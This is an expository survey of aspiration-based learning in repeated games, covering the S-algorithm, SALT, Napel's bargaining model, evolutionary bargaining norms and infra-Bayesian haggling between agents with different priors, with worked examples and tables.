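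A small random shift in one agent's aspiration can end mutual defection. Suppose both agents keep defecting, each getting 1, and a shift raises agent 1's aspiration to 1.2. A payoff of 1 no longer satisfies agent 1, so it eventually tries cooperating. It gets 0 and agent 2 gets 3, which raises agent 2's aspiration slightly above 1. When agent 1 goes back to defecting, both agents are dissatisfied with 1. If both then happen to switch to cooperating in the same round, each gets 2, which is more than either aspires to, so they keep cooperating.

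Mutual cooperation is much harder to end. If agent 1's aspiration shifts to 2.2, it may try defecting, and agent 2 will soon defect as well. But agents that aspire to about 2 aren't content with a payoff of 1, so they keep switching actions. They settle for mutual defection only once their aspirations fall to 1. With λ close to 1, this takes so many rounds that they almost certainly return to mutual cooperation first.

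The long-run outcome can take many rounds to appear, though. If each agent's aspiration shifts once in 10,000 rounds on average, two agents that start out content with mutual defection will wait about 5,000 rounds for the first shift.

### The S-algorithm

In *Learning To Cooperate in a Social Dilemma*, Stimpson and Goodrich turned the model into a simple program, later known as the S-algorithm. It relies on high starting aspirations instead of random shifts. A dissatisfied agent picks its next action at random from all its available actions, including the one it just took.

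```
set a high starting aspiration α and pick a first action
repeat every round:
    play the action and receive payoff r
    if r ≥ α:  keep the action for the next round
    otherwise: pick the next action at random
    α ← λα + (1 − λ)r
```

Here is one possible run in the prisoner's dilemma, with λ = 0.9 and both aspirations starting at 2.2:

| Round | Aspirations of A and B | Actions of A and B | Payoffs | Satisfied |
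|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 and 2.20 | defect, defect | 1 and 1 | neither |
| 2 | 2.08 and 2.08 | cooperate, defect | 0 and 3 | B |
| 3 | 1.87 and 2.17 | defect, defect | 1 and 1 | neither |
| 4 | 1.78 and 2.05 | defect, defect | 1 and 1 | neither |
| 5 | 1.71 and 1.95 | cooperate, cooperate | 2 and 2 | both |

From round 5 on, both agents cooperate in every round and their aspirations climb back towards 2. If they had cooperated in round 4, it would not have lasted, because B still aspired to 2.05.

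### Why slow adaptation helps

While both aspirations lie between 1 and 2, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both agents. They come to cooperate if they find this outcome before either aspiration drops to 1.

Suppose both agents aspire to 1.5 and one exploits the other. With λ = 0.5, the exploited agent's aspiration falls to 0.75, so mutual defection will satisfy it. With λ = 0.99, its aspiration falls only to 1.485, and it keeps searching.

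With λ = 0.5, a single exploitation permanently rules out mutual cooperation. The exploiter's aspiration rises, so it is dissatisfied when both defect and eventually tries cooperating. But its partner is content to defect and exploits it in turn. From then on, at least one of them is always content to defect, so they alternate between mutual defection and exploitation and earn 1.25 a round on average. If two such agents aspire to 1.5 and have just been dissatisfied with mutual defection, they have only a one-in-three chance of reaching mutual cooperation before one exploits the other.

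With λ = 0.99, the same two agents need eight rounds on average to find it. Their aspirations stay between 1 and 2 for the first 41 rounds, even if every payoff is the worst or the best possible, and the chance that the agents are still searching after 41 rounds is below 1%.

Slow adaptation also delays cooperation. If both agents start with an aspiration of 3, mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy them until their aspirations have fallen to 2. With λ = 0.99 this takes roughly 95 rounds, during which they earn about 1.4 a round. With λ = 0.999 it takes about 950 rounds. Two purchasing agents that deal with each other once a month would need about eight years to complete 95 rounds.

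### More agents and more choices

Stimpson and Goodrich tested the algorithm in a larger version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent divides units of a resource between a private goal and a group goal. In *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, they give an example with three agents that have two units each. If all three give both units to the group, each earns 1, and if nobody gives anything, each earns 0. An agent that gives both units while the others give nothing earns −1/3.

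When two agents with high starting aspirations played this game, their average payoff stayed high even with 20 units to divide. The average fell as the number of agents grew, and with ten agents and a moderate number of units it approached 0.5, the payoff from choosing at random. If dissatisfied agents each have two actions, the chance that they all cooperate in a given round is one in four for two agents and about one in a thousand for ten. Larger groups therefore need slower adaptation, which lengthens the search further.

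*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) corrected the 1998 model and extended it to any number of players. It proved that in generic coordination games, agents can spend a share of their time as close to 100% as one likes on efficient outcomes, provided aspirations move in small enough steps. The paper's definition of a coordination game requires a set of outcomes that every player likes at least as much as any outcome outside it. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this requirement because each player would rather exploit the other.

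### A narrow band of aspirations

Michael Macy and Andreas Flache reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (2002). Each of their simulated agents cooperates with some probability. An agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if the payoff exceeds its aspiration level, and less likely if the payoff falls short.

Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, replicated the model with fixed aspirations. In their main example, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, exploiting the other agent 4, and being exploited 0. Both agents aspire to 2. Each agent's probability of cooperating drifts towards 37%, where the forces pushing it up and down balance. The agents leave this level only if, by chance, they both cooperate several times in a row. Each success makes the next more likely, until they cooperate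 practically all the time. Flache and Macy (2002) call this a random walk into self-reinforcing cooperation, and found that two well-known learning models predict it.

Macy and Flache found that this works only within a narrow range of aspirations. The model's formulas, with a learning rate of 0.5, show why:

| Aspiration | How often each agent cooperates before the escape | Chance that an unbroken, permanent run of cooperation starts in a given round |
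|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 23% | 0.10% |
| 2.0 | 37% | 0.15% |
| 2.8 | 41% | practically zero |

With an aspiration of 2.8, an agent barely counts the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation as a success, so each round of mutual cooperation hardly makes the next more likely. If aspirations are above 3, mutual cooperation counts as a failure. If they are below 1, mutual defection counts as a success and the agents can get stuck in it.

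In Macy and Flache's simulations, adaptive aspirations moved away from this range. Agents that cooperated got used to a payoff of 3, so it stopped reinforcing cooperation, while agents that defected got used to 1 and stopped trying to escape.

This result differs from that of Karandikar and colleagues because the two models treat a payoff equal to the aspiration differently. In the 1998 model, an agent that receives such a payoff always repeats its action. In Macy and Flache's model, the payoff doesn't change the agent's probabilities, so an agent that cooperates 90% of the time continues to defect 10% of the time. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the theorems of the 1990s don't apply to Macy and Flache's agents, because the theorems assume a bias towards the most recent action, which these agents lack. Whether adaptive aspirations support cooperation therefore depends on how the learning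 rule treats a payoff equal to the aspiration, which a programmer might consider a minor detail.

"Slow learning" also means different things in the two models. In the 1998 model, it means that aspirations change slowly, which helps the agents. In Macy and Flache's model, it means that agents change their probabilities slowly, so they need a much longer lucky run to escape and can spend a very long time near 37%.

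The starting point can also have a permanent effect. Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, studied agents that keep their aspirations fixed over many plays and then adjust them to the average payoff. In their model, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, and agents can reach either one from a range of starting aspirations.

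### Where to start

Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, worked out when the S-algorithm reaches an efficient outcome in games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The agents' aspirations have to enter a region in which at least one outcome satisfies everybody, every such outcome is close to efficient, and the agents can still reach one of them. All two-player games have such a region, as did nearly all the random three- and four-player games that Crandall and Goodrich generated, but getting the aspirations into it is harder.

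Agents usually learn to cooperate if their aspirations start at the highest possible payoff. In one version of the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for both but risky, two cooperators got 100 each, two defectors got 50 each, and an agent that cooperated alone lost 125. Three standard learning algorithms ended up defecting for the safe 50, while the S-algorithm learned to cooperate. In 50 random two-player games, the S-algorithm settled on an outcome within about 100 rounds and earned more on average than the other three, which still hadn't settled after 15,000 rounds.

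But the highest starting aspiration is not always the best. In a game that Crandall and Goodrich designed as a test, the best outcome gives the row player 100 and the column player 75. The row player also has a safe action that always gives it 88. If both start with an aspiration of 100, the row player's aspiration falls to 88 before the column player's falls to 75. The row player then settles on the safe action, and the column player gets at most 50. A column player with a lower starting aspiration could have accepted 75 in time, but an agent that doesn't know the other's payoffs can't work this out in advance.

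### Opponents that take advantage

All these successes come from self-play, in which an algorithm plays copies of itself. Against an opponent that always defects, the S-algorithm does reasonably well, because its aspiration falls until the payoff from mutual defection meets it. A cleverer opponent can manipulate the aspiration, a tactic Crandall and Goodrich call pumping.

In their example, action A yields the agent 4 or −9 and action B yields 3 or 2, depending on the opponent's move. The agent can guarantee itself 2 by always playing B. The opponent first makes B yield 3 for a while, so that the agent's aspiration rises, and then makes B yield 2. The dissatisfied agent tries A and loses 9. After enough losses, the agent is content with 2 again, and the opponent starts over.

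The opponent in this test could see the agent's aspiration and next move, which real opponents rarely can. However, an ordinary learning algorithm, WoLF-PHC, also learned to hold the S-algorithm below its guaranteed payoff in a similar game when λ was 0.99. When λ was 0.999, the S-algorithm got more than the guarantee. Slower adaptation reduces the gain from pumping because the aspiration tracks the long-run average instead of the last few payoffs, but it doesn't rule pumping out.

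Crandall and Goodrich's remedy is a variant called SALT (S-algorithm with Learned Trembles). It first plays at random to estimate its highest payoff and the best payoff it can guarantee itself. From time to time it resets its aspiration to a new value and records what it earns until the next reset. It increasingly chooses the values that have earned it the most. If the new value is no higher than the guaranteed payoff, it plays the safe action until the next reset.

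This makes SALT secure, meaning that its long-run average payoff is almost certain to be at least roughly the guaranteed payoff, whatever the opponent does. If resetting to a high aspiration lets an opponent exploit SALT, the earnings recorded for that aspiration fall below what the safe action earns, and SALT stops choosing that aspiration.

The guarantee is weak in some games because it covers only what an agent can secure with one fixed action. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, any fixed choice can lose every time. So the guaranteed payoff is only −1, although a player that chooses at random can secure an average of 0.

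The resets also reduce SALT's dependence on its starting aspiration. SALT found the best outcome in the game with the safe payoff of 88, and in random games it earned more than the S-algorithm but took longer to learn. In the group dilemma, its payoffs fell sharply as players were added, unless it spent longer trying different aspirations. Crandall and Goodrich ran these group experiments for 800,000 rounds, far more than most negotiators will have.

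### Noisy payoffs

Crandall and Goodrich assume that the same actions always produce the same payoffs. If they don't, a satisfied agent may not stay satisfied. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each agent 1.5 or 2.5 with equal probability instead of a steady 2. Once the agents' aspirations have settled near 2, each agent is dissatisfied in half of the rounds, and a dissatisfied agent defects half of the time. The chance that both cooperate again in the next round is only 56%, so cooperation lasts little more than two rounds on average. To prevent this, an agent could accept payoffs up to 0.5 below its aspiration, but with an aspiration of 1.5 it would then also accept mutual defection.

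Mistakes in choosing actions cause similar problems. Izquierdo and colleagues found that even slight randomness in agents' actions can greatly change the behaviour of Macy and Flache's model.

### Partners that are not copies

Two agents that adapt at different speeds can still reach mutual cooperation. Suppose one S-algorithm agent has λ = 0.5, the other has λ = 0.99, and both start with an aspiration of 1.5. The fast agent is often satisfied with mutual defection, but the slow one isn't and keeps trying to cooperate. Each attempt gives the fast agent a payoff of 3, which raises its aspiration and makes it dissatisfied with mutual defection again. As long as the slow agent's aspiration stays between 1 and 2, they take about 12 rounds on average to reach mutual cooperation, compared with 8 for two slow agents. During the search, the slow agent earns about 1 a round and the fast one about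 1.5.

Small differences between the agents can also lower their payoffs. In one of Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, three S-algorithm agents estimated their highest payoffs over observation periods of different lengths, and so began lowering their aspirations at different times. Their average payoff was about 0.85, when they could have had 1.

Slow adaptation may even be the wrong choice when the partner is a different kind of agent. *When Aspiring and Rational Agents Strive to Coordinate* (Roy, 2023) pairs an aspiration-driven player with one that always maximises its immediate payoff, in a game where both prefer the same outcome. If the maximiser occasionally makes small mistakes, the two reach that outcome most of the time, provided that aspirations change quickly enough.

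SALT did well against a wider range of partners. In random games, it scored higher than each of the four other learning algorithms it played against, including the S-algorithm. Crandall and Goodrich also simulated a population in which successful algorithms became more common, and SALT soon dominated it. These tests used the simple learners of 2008, so they don't show how SALT would fare against a modern language model that can recognise the pattern in its behaviour.

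Crandall and other colleagues later tested a descendant of these algorithms with people, in *Cooperating with machines* (2018). The algorithm uses an aspiration level to choose among whole strategies, such as cooperating until the other player defects and then punishing it, rather than single actions. It can also exchange simple messages with its partner. In a variety of repeated two-player games, it cooperated with people and other algorithms at levels comparable to those among people. Because it combined aspirations with ready-made strategies and messages, the result does not show that slowly falling aspirations would have produced this cooperation on their own.

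### Changing partners

An agent that meets a new partner every round can't settle into cooperation with any of them. *Convergence of aspirations and (partial) cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Vega Redondo and Palomino, 1996) models a large population of such agents, who share one aspiration level. If the agents respond strongly enough to dissatisfaction, some cooperation survives, but the share of cooperators always stays below half.

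More recent work on populations again finds that the level of aspiration matters. In *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (2023), agents compare their payoffs with an aspiration instead of imitating successful neighbours. This favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where imitation favours defection, though the effect is not proportional to the aspiration level. In *Dynamic aspiration based on Win-Stay-Lose-Learn rule in spatial prisoner’s dilemma game* (2021), Shi, Wei and colleagues had players on a network adjust their aspirations in response to payoffs, and found that different starting aspirations led to different long-run outcomes.

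Cooperation between agents can harm others. Dixon (2000) modelled an economy of many markets, each with a few competing firms that aspire to the average profit across the economy. Over time, this strongly pushes the firms in each market towards collusion, because when one market colludes, average profits rise, and firms that are still competing become dissatisfied and try something else. Pricing programs that learn in this way could keep prices high without being told to.

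## Who gains when several efficient outcomes compete?

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two satisficing agents to settle into, but agents that divide a surplus can settle into several efficient outcomes, and they disagree about which is best. Napel applied the learning rule of Karandikar and colleagues to a very small game of this kind.

### Two ways to divide four

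Two agents have 4 units to divide, say a discount of $4,000. One of them, the proposer, offers the other either half or a quarter. The responder always accepts half, which gives each agent 2. If offered a quarter, the responder can accept, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1, or refuse, which gives both 0. They play repeatedly and never swap roles.

The game is a simplified version of the *ultimatum game*, in which one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Standard theory predicts a 3–1 split, because a responder that cares only about its own payoff prefers 1 to 0. In experiments, however, people often offer half.

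The agents follow the same rule as in the prisoner's dilemma, including the occasional random shocks to their aspirations. Even an agent whose payoff falls far below its aspiration may repeat its action.

Without shocks, the agents eventually settle into 2–2, 3–1 or permanent refusal, and their starting point influences which. With shocks, permanent refusal disappears in the limit as the shocks become rare and the aspirations adapt ever more slowly (Napel's first theorem). Permanent refusal is even easier to end than mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because only one agent has to change its action. Either the proposer offers half or the responder accepts a quarter. The agents would also need a long time to get used to a payoff of 0 again. With λ = 0.99, an aspiration takes about 300 rounds of refusal to fall from 2 to 0.1, and one of the agents will almost certainly try something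 else before then.

The second theorem shows that the division depends on how shocks move the aspirations. The agents may spend nearly all their time at 3–1, nearly all at 2–2, or a substantial share at each. If a shock can move an aspiration to any level, both divisions persist. The model therefore firmly predicts efficiency but does not predict who gets more.

Napel's proofs rely on a theorem from the 1998 model that Chasparis and colleagues later corrected. Their correction covers shocks of a simpler form and probably extends to the shocks in Napel's model. Their own efficiency theorem doesn't cover this game, because it requires the players' payoffs in each outcome to be fairly similar. Napel's simulations don't depend on the faulty step.

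### When no division satisfies both

Which divisions can last depends on what the two agents currently aspire to:

| Proposer aspires to | Responder aspires to | Divisions that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 1 or less | 2–2 and 3–1 |
| 2 or less | between 1 and 2 | 2–2 |
| between 2 and 3 | 1 or less | 3–1 |
| between 2 and 3 | between 1 and 2 | none |

In the last case the agents are in conflict, and one aspiration has to fall before they can settle. If the proposer's aspiration drops to 2 first, they will probably end up at 2–2. If the responder's aspiration drops to 1 first, they will probably end up at 3–1.

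Suppose the agents have been dividing equally and a shock raises the proposer's aspiration to 2.1. The proposer tries offering a quarter of the total, and the responder, whose aspiration is still 2, starts refusing. With λ = 0.99, five refusals bring the proposer's aspiration back below 2, but it would take 69 to lower the responder's to the 1 it is being offered, so the equal split almost certainly returns.

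If the shock raises the proposer's aspiration to 2.9, 37 refusals are needed to bring it down. During a dispute this long, the responder is likely to accept a quarter now and then, and each time it does, the proposer's aspiration rises and the responder's falls. The dispute can then end at either the equal split or 3–1. So if large shocks happen only at one of these divisions, the other prevails in the long run.

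A model that can produce either division, depending on the shocks chosen, can be criticized for explaining too much. Napel acknowledges that the economists Bergin and Lipman give a general warning of this kind, but replies that only highly implausible shocks would sustain permanent refusal.

### What happens away from the limit

The theorems describe what happens as shocks become extremely rare and aspirations adapt extremely slowly. Napel therefore also ran simulations with more ordinary settings. In the reference case, λ was 0.8, each agent's aspiration received a shock once in 20 rounds on average, and even an agent whose payoff fell far below its aspiration repeated its action with probability 0.7. The shocks were mostly small, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

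Over 20 million rounds, the agents split the payoff equally in about 62% of rounds and 3–1 in about 37%. They disagreed in 1.5%. The proposer averaged about 2.34 and the responder 1.60, so together they got 3.94 of the possible 4. Near-efficiency evidently doesn't require aspirations to adapt as slowly as the theorem assumes.

The agents kept to one division for a long time until a dispute moved them to the other, rather than alternating between the two each round. Such moves are usually contested. If the responder is used to 2 and the proposer begins to offer a quarter every time, the reference settings imply only about a 3% chance that the responder gets used to 1 without ever refusing.

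### Traits that win a larger share

Napel then varied the agents' traits one at a time. An agent got more on average if its own aspiration adapted more slowly. For example, a proposer starts out aspiring to 2.5 and a responder to 1.5, and they disagree every round. With λ = 0.9 for both, the proposer's aspiration falls below 2 after three rounds and the responder's falls below 1 after four, so neither has much of an advantage. If the proposer adapts more slowly, with λ = 0.98, its aspiration takes 12 rounds to fall below 2. After the fourth round, 3–1 is the only division that satisfies both, and it remains so for eight rounds.

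Agents also gained from being reluctant to switch actions after a large disappointment, because once the agents are in conflict, the one that switches first is likely to end up with the division it likes less. Being quick to switch after a small disappointment helped too, though less clearly. It leads a proposer that aspires to slightly more than 2 to challenge the equal split sooner.

Finally, agents did better if their aspirations received larger or more frequent shocks. The shocks went in both directions, but the benefit came from the upward ones. An upward shock makes an agent challenge a division it dislikes, and if the challenge succeeds, the better division can last a long time. A downward shock usually doesn't hurt an agent that already has its preferred division, because the other agent can't see that the first would now accept less.

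Some evidence from people also suggests this. Napel cites experiments by Friedman and others in which participants acted as competing firms with little information about the market, and slow movers had an advantage. *Satisficing and fairness in ultimatum bargaining game experiments* (2002) found that a related satisficing model was consistent with between 77.7% and 96.7% of the behaviour in an earlier set of ultimatum experiments. The fit is close, but the model takes people's starting aspirations as given.

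### What stubbornness costs the pair

When Napel made both agents more reluctant to switch, they disagreed more often and their joint payoff fell. To see why, suppose the proposer has just offered a quarter, the responder has refused, and both aspire to much more than 0. The refusals continue until at least one agent changes its action, which takes longer when both are more reluctant to switch. If only the responder changes, they divide 3–1 in the proposer's favor. If the proposer changes, with or without the responder, they divide equally.

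| Chance that the proposer repeats its action | Chance that the responder repeats its action | Average rounds of refusal | Chance that they next divide 3–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 85% |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 10.3 | 49% |

Each agent improves its odds of getting the outcome it prefers by being more stubborn, whatever the other agent is like. When both are stubborn, the odds are nearly even again, but they go without any payoff for about ten rounds instead of two. The division they then reach may not last, because the agent that gave way can still be dissatisfied. Conceding slowly in a single negotiation creates the same dilemma. In repeated play the loss can recur, because every new shock may start another dispute.

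The incentive to be erratic is a problem for the first theorem, which assumes that shocks are rare. If frequent shocks raise an agent's earnings, companies that select agents by earnings may end up with more erratic ones. Napel asks whether the limit of rare shocks would then matter much in practice, and leaves the question open.

### How far the findings carry

Napel's comparisons change one trait at a time and keep the others at the reference settings, so they don't show that an agent with all the favourable traits would do best, or that slow adaptation helps against every kind of opponent. Roles are fixed, so a responder can never make an offer. Payoffs are also exact, which is rare in practice. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that researchers had hardly studied noisy payoffs in this family of rules.

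Allowing only two offers is also a severe restriction. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* argues that a two-offer game is a poor stand-in for the full ultimatum game unless one works out how the two are related. Napel thought larger action sets would make mathematical analysis considerably harder.

Nax (2015), in *Equity dynamics in bargaining without information exchange*, carried out such an analysis with a different rule. Any number of agents repeatedly demand shares of a surplus, and they see only their own payoffs. If the demands fit within the surplus, each agent gets what it demanded, and an agent occasionally raises its demand by one small step. If the demands exceed the surplus, nobody gets anything, and an agent lowers its demand by one step with a probability proportional to the demand.

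Suppose two agents demand $7,000 and $3,000 of a $10,000 discount, in steps of $500. Eventually one of them asks for another $500, and both are equally likely to do so. The demands then exceed the discount until one agent backs down, and the agent with the larger demand is at least twice as likely to do so. Its share therefore tends to shrink over time. Nax proved that with small enough steps, the agents divide the surplus almost equally most of the time, wherever they start. The time this takes grows with the square of the number of agents.

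Stubbornness gains nothing here, unlike in Napel, because Nax gives every agent the same readiness to back down. If one agent were half as likely as the other to lower a demand of a given size, the two would back down equally often when the more stubborn one had two thirds of the surplus and the other had one third. So a larger set of demands need not remove the advantage of stubbornness, but it ends the proposer's privileged position, and identical agents then have no reason to end up with different shares.

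Agents can also get equal shares by taking turns. Chasparis and colleagues consider devices that share a radio channel. In each round, only the device with the highest transmission power gets through, and if there is a tie, none do. They show that in symmetric games of this type, agents that use aspiration learning succeed equally often in the long run.

### Equal division in other models

In Peyton Young's 1993 model, which many later ones build on, agents have no aspirations. Members of two populations meet at random and each demands a share. Each chooses the best reply to a sample of the other side's past demands, but sometimes makes mistakes. In the long run, the populations spend most of their time at the division that takes the most mistakes to dislodge.

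Suppose each agent samples 40 past demands, the current norm is 80–20, and demands move in steps of 10. An agent that expects 80 will settle for 70 once it thinks the chance of being refused 80 is at least one in eight, so five mistaken demands in its sample are enough. An agent that expects 20 will settle for 10 only once that chance reaches one half, which takes 20 mistakes. Agents with large shares concede more readily because they have more to lose from a refusal. At 50–50, it takes eight mistakes to move either side, which makes this the hardest division to dislodge.

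Equal division depends on the two sides being alike. If one side samples 80 past demands instead of 40, it takes twice as many mistakes by the other side to make it lower its demand, and the most durable division gives it about two thirds. In Young's model, the better-informed side gets a larger share, whereas Napel's agents gain by responding less to what they observe.

Toughness can also reduce a side's share. *Perseverance, Information and Stochastically Stable Outcomes* (Agastya, 1994) changes Young's model so that when two demands add up to less than the surplus, each side also takes a fixed fraction of what remains. The side that takes the larger fraction is called more perseverant. If one side takes 80% of the remainder and the other 20%, and both value money in proportion to its amount, the first gets only about 20% of the surplus. It loses little by lowering its demand, because it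 recovers most of the difference, so a few mistakes by the other side are enough to make it do so. This doesn't conflict with Napel's result, because Napel's persistent agents, unlike Agastya's perseverant ones, are slow to give way.

Other models favour equality more strongly. In *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, Khan (2018) models competition between rules for responding to past demands and finds that everyone demanding half is the only state that new rules cannot destabilise. In *Bargaining with neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) find that agents who bargain with neighbours and imitate them almost always reach fair division, and do so quickly, whereas agents who bargain with strangers reach it only sometimes. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* combines theory with an experiment in which participants did not know their opponents'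 payoffs. It concludes that the egalitarian solution is the most likely long-run norm of the four it considers, although the experiment was too short to observe the long run.

### Opponents that notice

None of Napel's agents learns that the other is stubborn. Napel thought people might learn to exploit satisficing programs and proposed having them play against each other. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) added agents to Young's model that anticipate the other side's best reply, and Young's result largely held.

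However, recognising a stubborn opponent does not necessarily help, because an agent that adapts to everyone rewards those who demand too much. *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) models competition between obstinate agents, which make the same demand of everyone, and sophisticated agents, which adapt to their opponent. When the size of the surplus is certain, obstinate agents that insist on at least half prevail, and everyone divides the surplus equally. When the size is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail.

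In *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) found that adaptable agents can undermine equal division even when the surplus is certain. They simulated 100 agents that copied successful strategies and occasionally switched to a random one. When all available strategies were obstinate, the population soon settled on demanding half and stayed there. When agents could also choose to adapt to their opponent, the norm broke down repeatedly.

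An adaptable agent gets half when all the others demand half, so nothing stops adaptable agents from becoming common. Then a random change produces an agent that demands everything. Adaptable opponents give in to it, so others copy it, and soon greedy agents mostly meet each other and get nothing. In one run, the equal split lasted for more than 20,000 periods, followed by almost 10,000 periods of inflated demands and frequent disagreement.

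The agents' losses depended on how they learned. The average payoff would have been 0.50 if every pair had agreed. It was 0.30 when all the agents updated together every 50 periods and each copied the best of five randomly chosen agents, and 0.46 when each copied the best of all 100. In the runs that Dawid and Dermietzel describe, faster imitation made breakdowns more frequent but much shorter.

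## Can agents with different priors haggle their way to agreement?

An agent needs a model of its opponent's behaviour to recognise that the opponent is stubborn, and such a model is hard to build when the opponent is as complex as the agent. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that expands a draft by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, proposes a way for agents that play the same game repeatedly to avoid this difficulty. Each agent starts with optimistic hypotheses about the other and gives them up as they fail, so it demands less over time.

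### An opponent as complex as oneself

Suppose Alice and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Alice considers three strategies Bob might be using: always cooperate, always defect, or *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies Alice's previous action. She works out which one fits his play and responds to it. Her own strategy isn't on the list, so if Bob does the same with an identical list, neither list contains the other agent's strategy. Adding Alice's strategy to both lists doesn't help, because the best response to the longer list is usually yet another strategy.

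A Bayesian agent can learn to predict Bob only if its prior gives Bob's actual behaviour a positive probability, however small. If the probability starts at zero, no evidence can raise it. Game theorists call this the *grain of truth problem*.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) offers a solution based on reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It uses them to construct a class of strategies that includes the best responses to its own members, and shows that Bayesian players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. But many different sets of answers would make such a device consistent, and the haggling post's objection is that all the agents must somehow pick the same one. Convergence to a Nash equilibrium also doesn't guarantee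 an efficient outcome, since permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still count the problem as open, because they want a class of strategies that is both general and natural.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for cases in which the true environment may not be among those an agent can consider, as the podcast AXRP (2021) describes it. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the other agent's behaviour and leave the rest open. The agent assigns no probabilities to the rest (economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*) and prepares for the worst case the hypothesis allows.

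Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. One option gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another gives the same reward with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent picks the second because it guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It keeps picking the second even if the first does better for a while, because an adversary might be choosing new probabilities each round.

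The hypotheses in the haggling proposal are simpler still. Each is a small machine with a finite number of states. For every state and every action the agent might take, it lists the actions the other agent could take in that round. There are no probabilities, so a single action that isn't on the list refutes the hypothesis. Its *value* is the average payoff the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection 1 each, and exploitation 3 and 0, a very patient agent would value four hypotheses as follows:

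| Hypothesis about the other agent | Best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It always cooperates | always defect | 3 |
| It cooperates unless the agent has just defected twice in a row | defect every second round | 2.5 |
| It plays tit-for-tat | always cooperate | 2 |
| It may do anything | always defect | 1 |

Every agent has the last hypothesis on its list. No observation can refute it, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

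### How the demand falls

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Keep the hypotheses that fit everything observed so far.
2. Among these, find the ones with the highest value.
3. Draw one of them at random, in proportion to its prior probability.
4. Follow the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation refutes it, then go back to step 1.

The agent chooses a hypothesis optimistically but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. Its demand is the value of the hypothesis it is currently following. The demand can fall but never rise, because observations only remove hypotheses from the list.

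Two agents with only the four hypotheses in the table would do badly. Both start by defecting because each believes the other always cooperates. Each then sees the other defect, which refutes the first three hypotheses, since all three predict cooperation in the first round. Both agents lower their demands from 3 to 1 and defect forever. To haggle, they need many hypotheses with values between 1 and 3, including some that early defection wouldn't refute.

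An agent's prior indirectly sets how fast its demand falls. The agent lowers its demand only when every hypothesis at the current level has failed, so the number of ambitious hypotheses on its list matters more than their probabilities, which affect only the order in which it tries them. In the post's setup, each agent has a prior favouring simple hypotheses and keeps those below a complexity limit. Suppose one agent's list has 50 hypotheses worth more than 2, another's has 100, and each hypothesis takes 20 rounds to fail. If they fail one at a time, the first agent's demand reaches 2 after 1,000 rounds and the second's after 2,000.

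### What a single agent can count on

The post's Proposition 1 concerns a single agent facing any environment. If a hypothesis on the agent's list is true and has positive prior probability, a sufficiently patient agent will get at least roughly that hypothesis's value on average.

The agent always follows a hypothesis worth at least as much as the true one. As long as observations fit that hypothesis, it earns about what the hypothesis is worth, apart from a limited number of rounds. The list is finite, so the total loss is limited too. By the proof's last step, the average payoff falls short of the true hypothesis's value by at most

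3 × (1 − δ) × H × N² × R,

where δ is the agent's patience, H the number of hypotheses, N the largest number of states in any of them, and R the largest difference between two payoffs. For 100 hypotheses with up to 10 states in the prisoner's dilemma, this comes to 90,000 × (1 − δ). To keep the shortfall below 0.1, the agent needs a patience of about 0.999999, at which a payoff a million rounds away still keeps 37% of its value. This is a worst-case bound, and an agent may well learn much faster.

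The proof also assumes that the agent can always return to the starting state of a hypothesis. This excludes a "grim" opponent, which cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects forever. A haggling agent that defects in the first round can never get a payoff of more than 1 per round from such an opponent afterwards.

A second proposition covers the infinite set of all hypotheses of this kind by giving more patient agents longer lists.

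Neither proposition shows that two haggling agents will cooperate. Each agent is probably too complex to match any specific hypothesis on the other's list, so the only hypothesis sure to be true is that the other agent may do anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, this hypothesis guarantees an agent only a payoff of 1, the same as permanent mutual defection.

### Passwords

To explain how the agents could do better, the post introduces *password hypotheses*. Under such a hypothesis, the other agent may do anything until the agent plays a certain sequence of actions, the password. After that, the other agent cooperates for as long as the agent does. If the agent deviates, it has to enter the password again.

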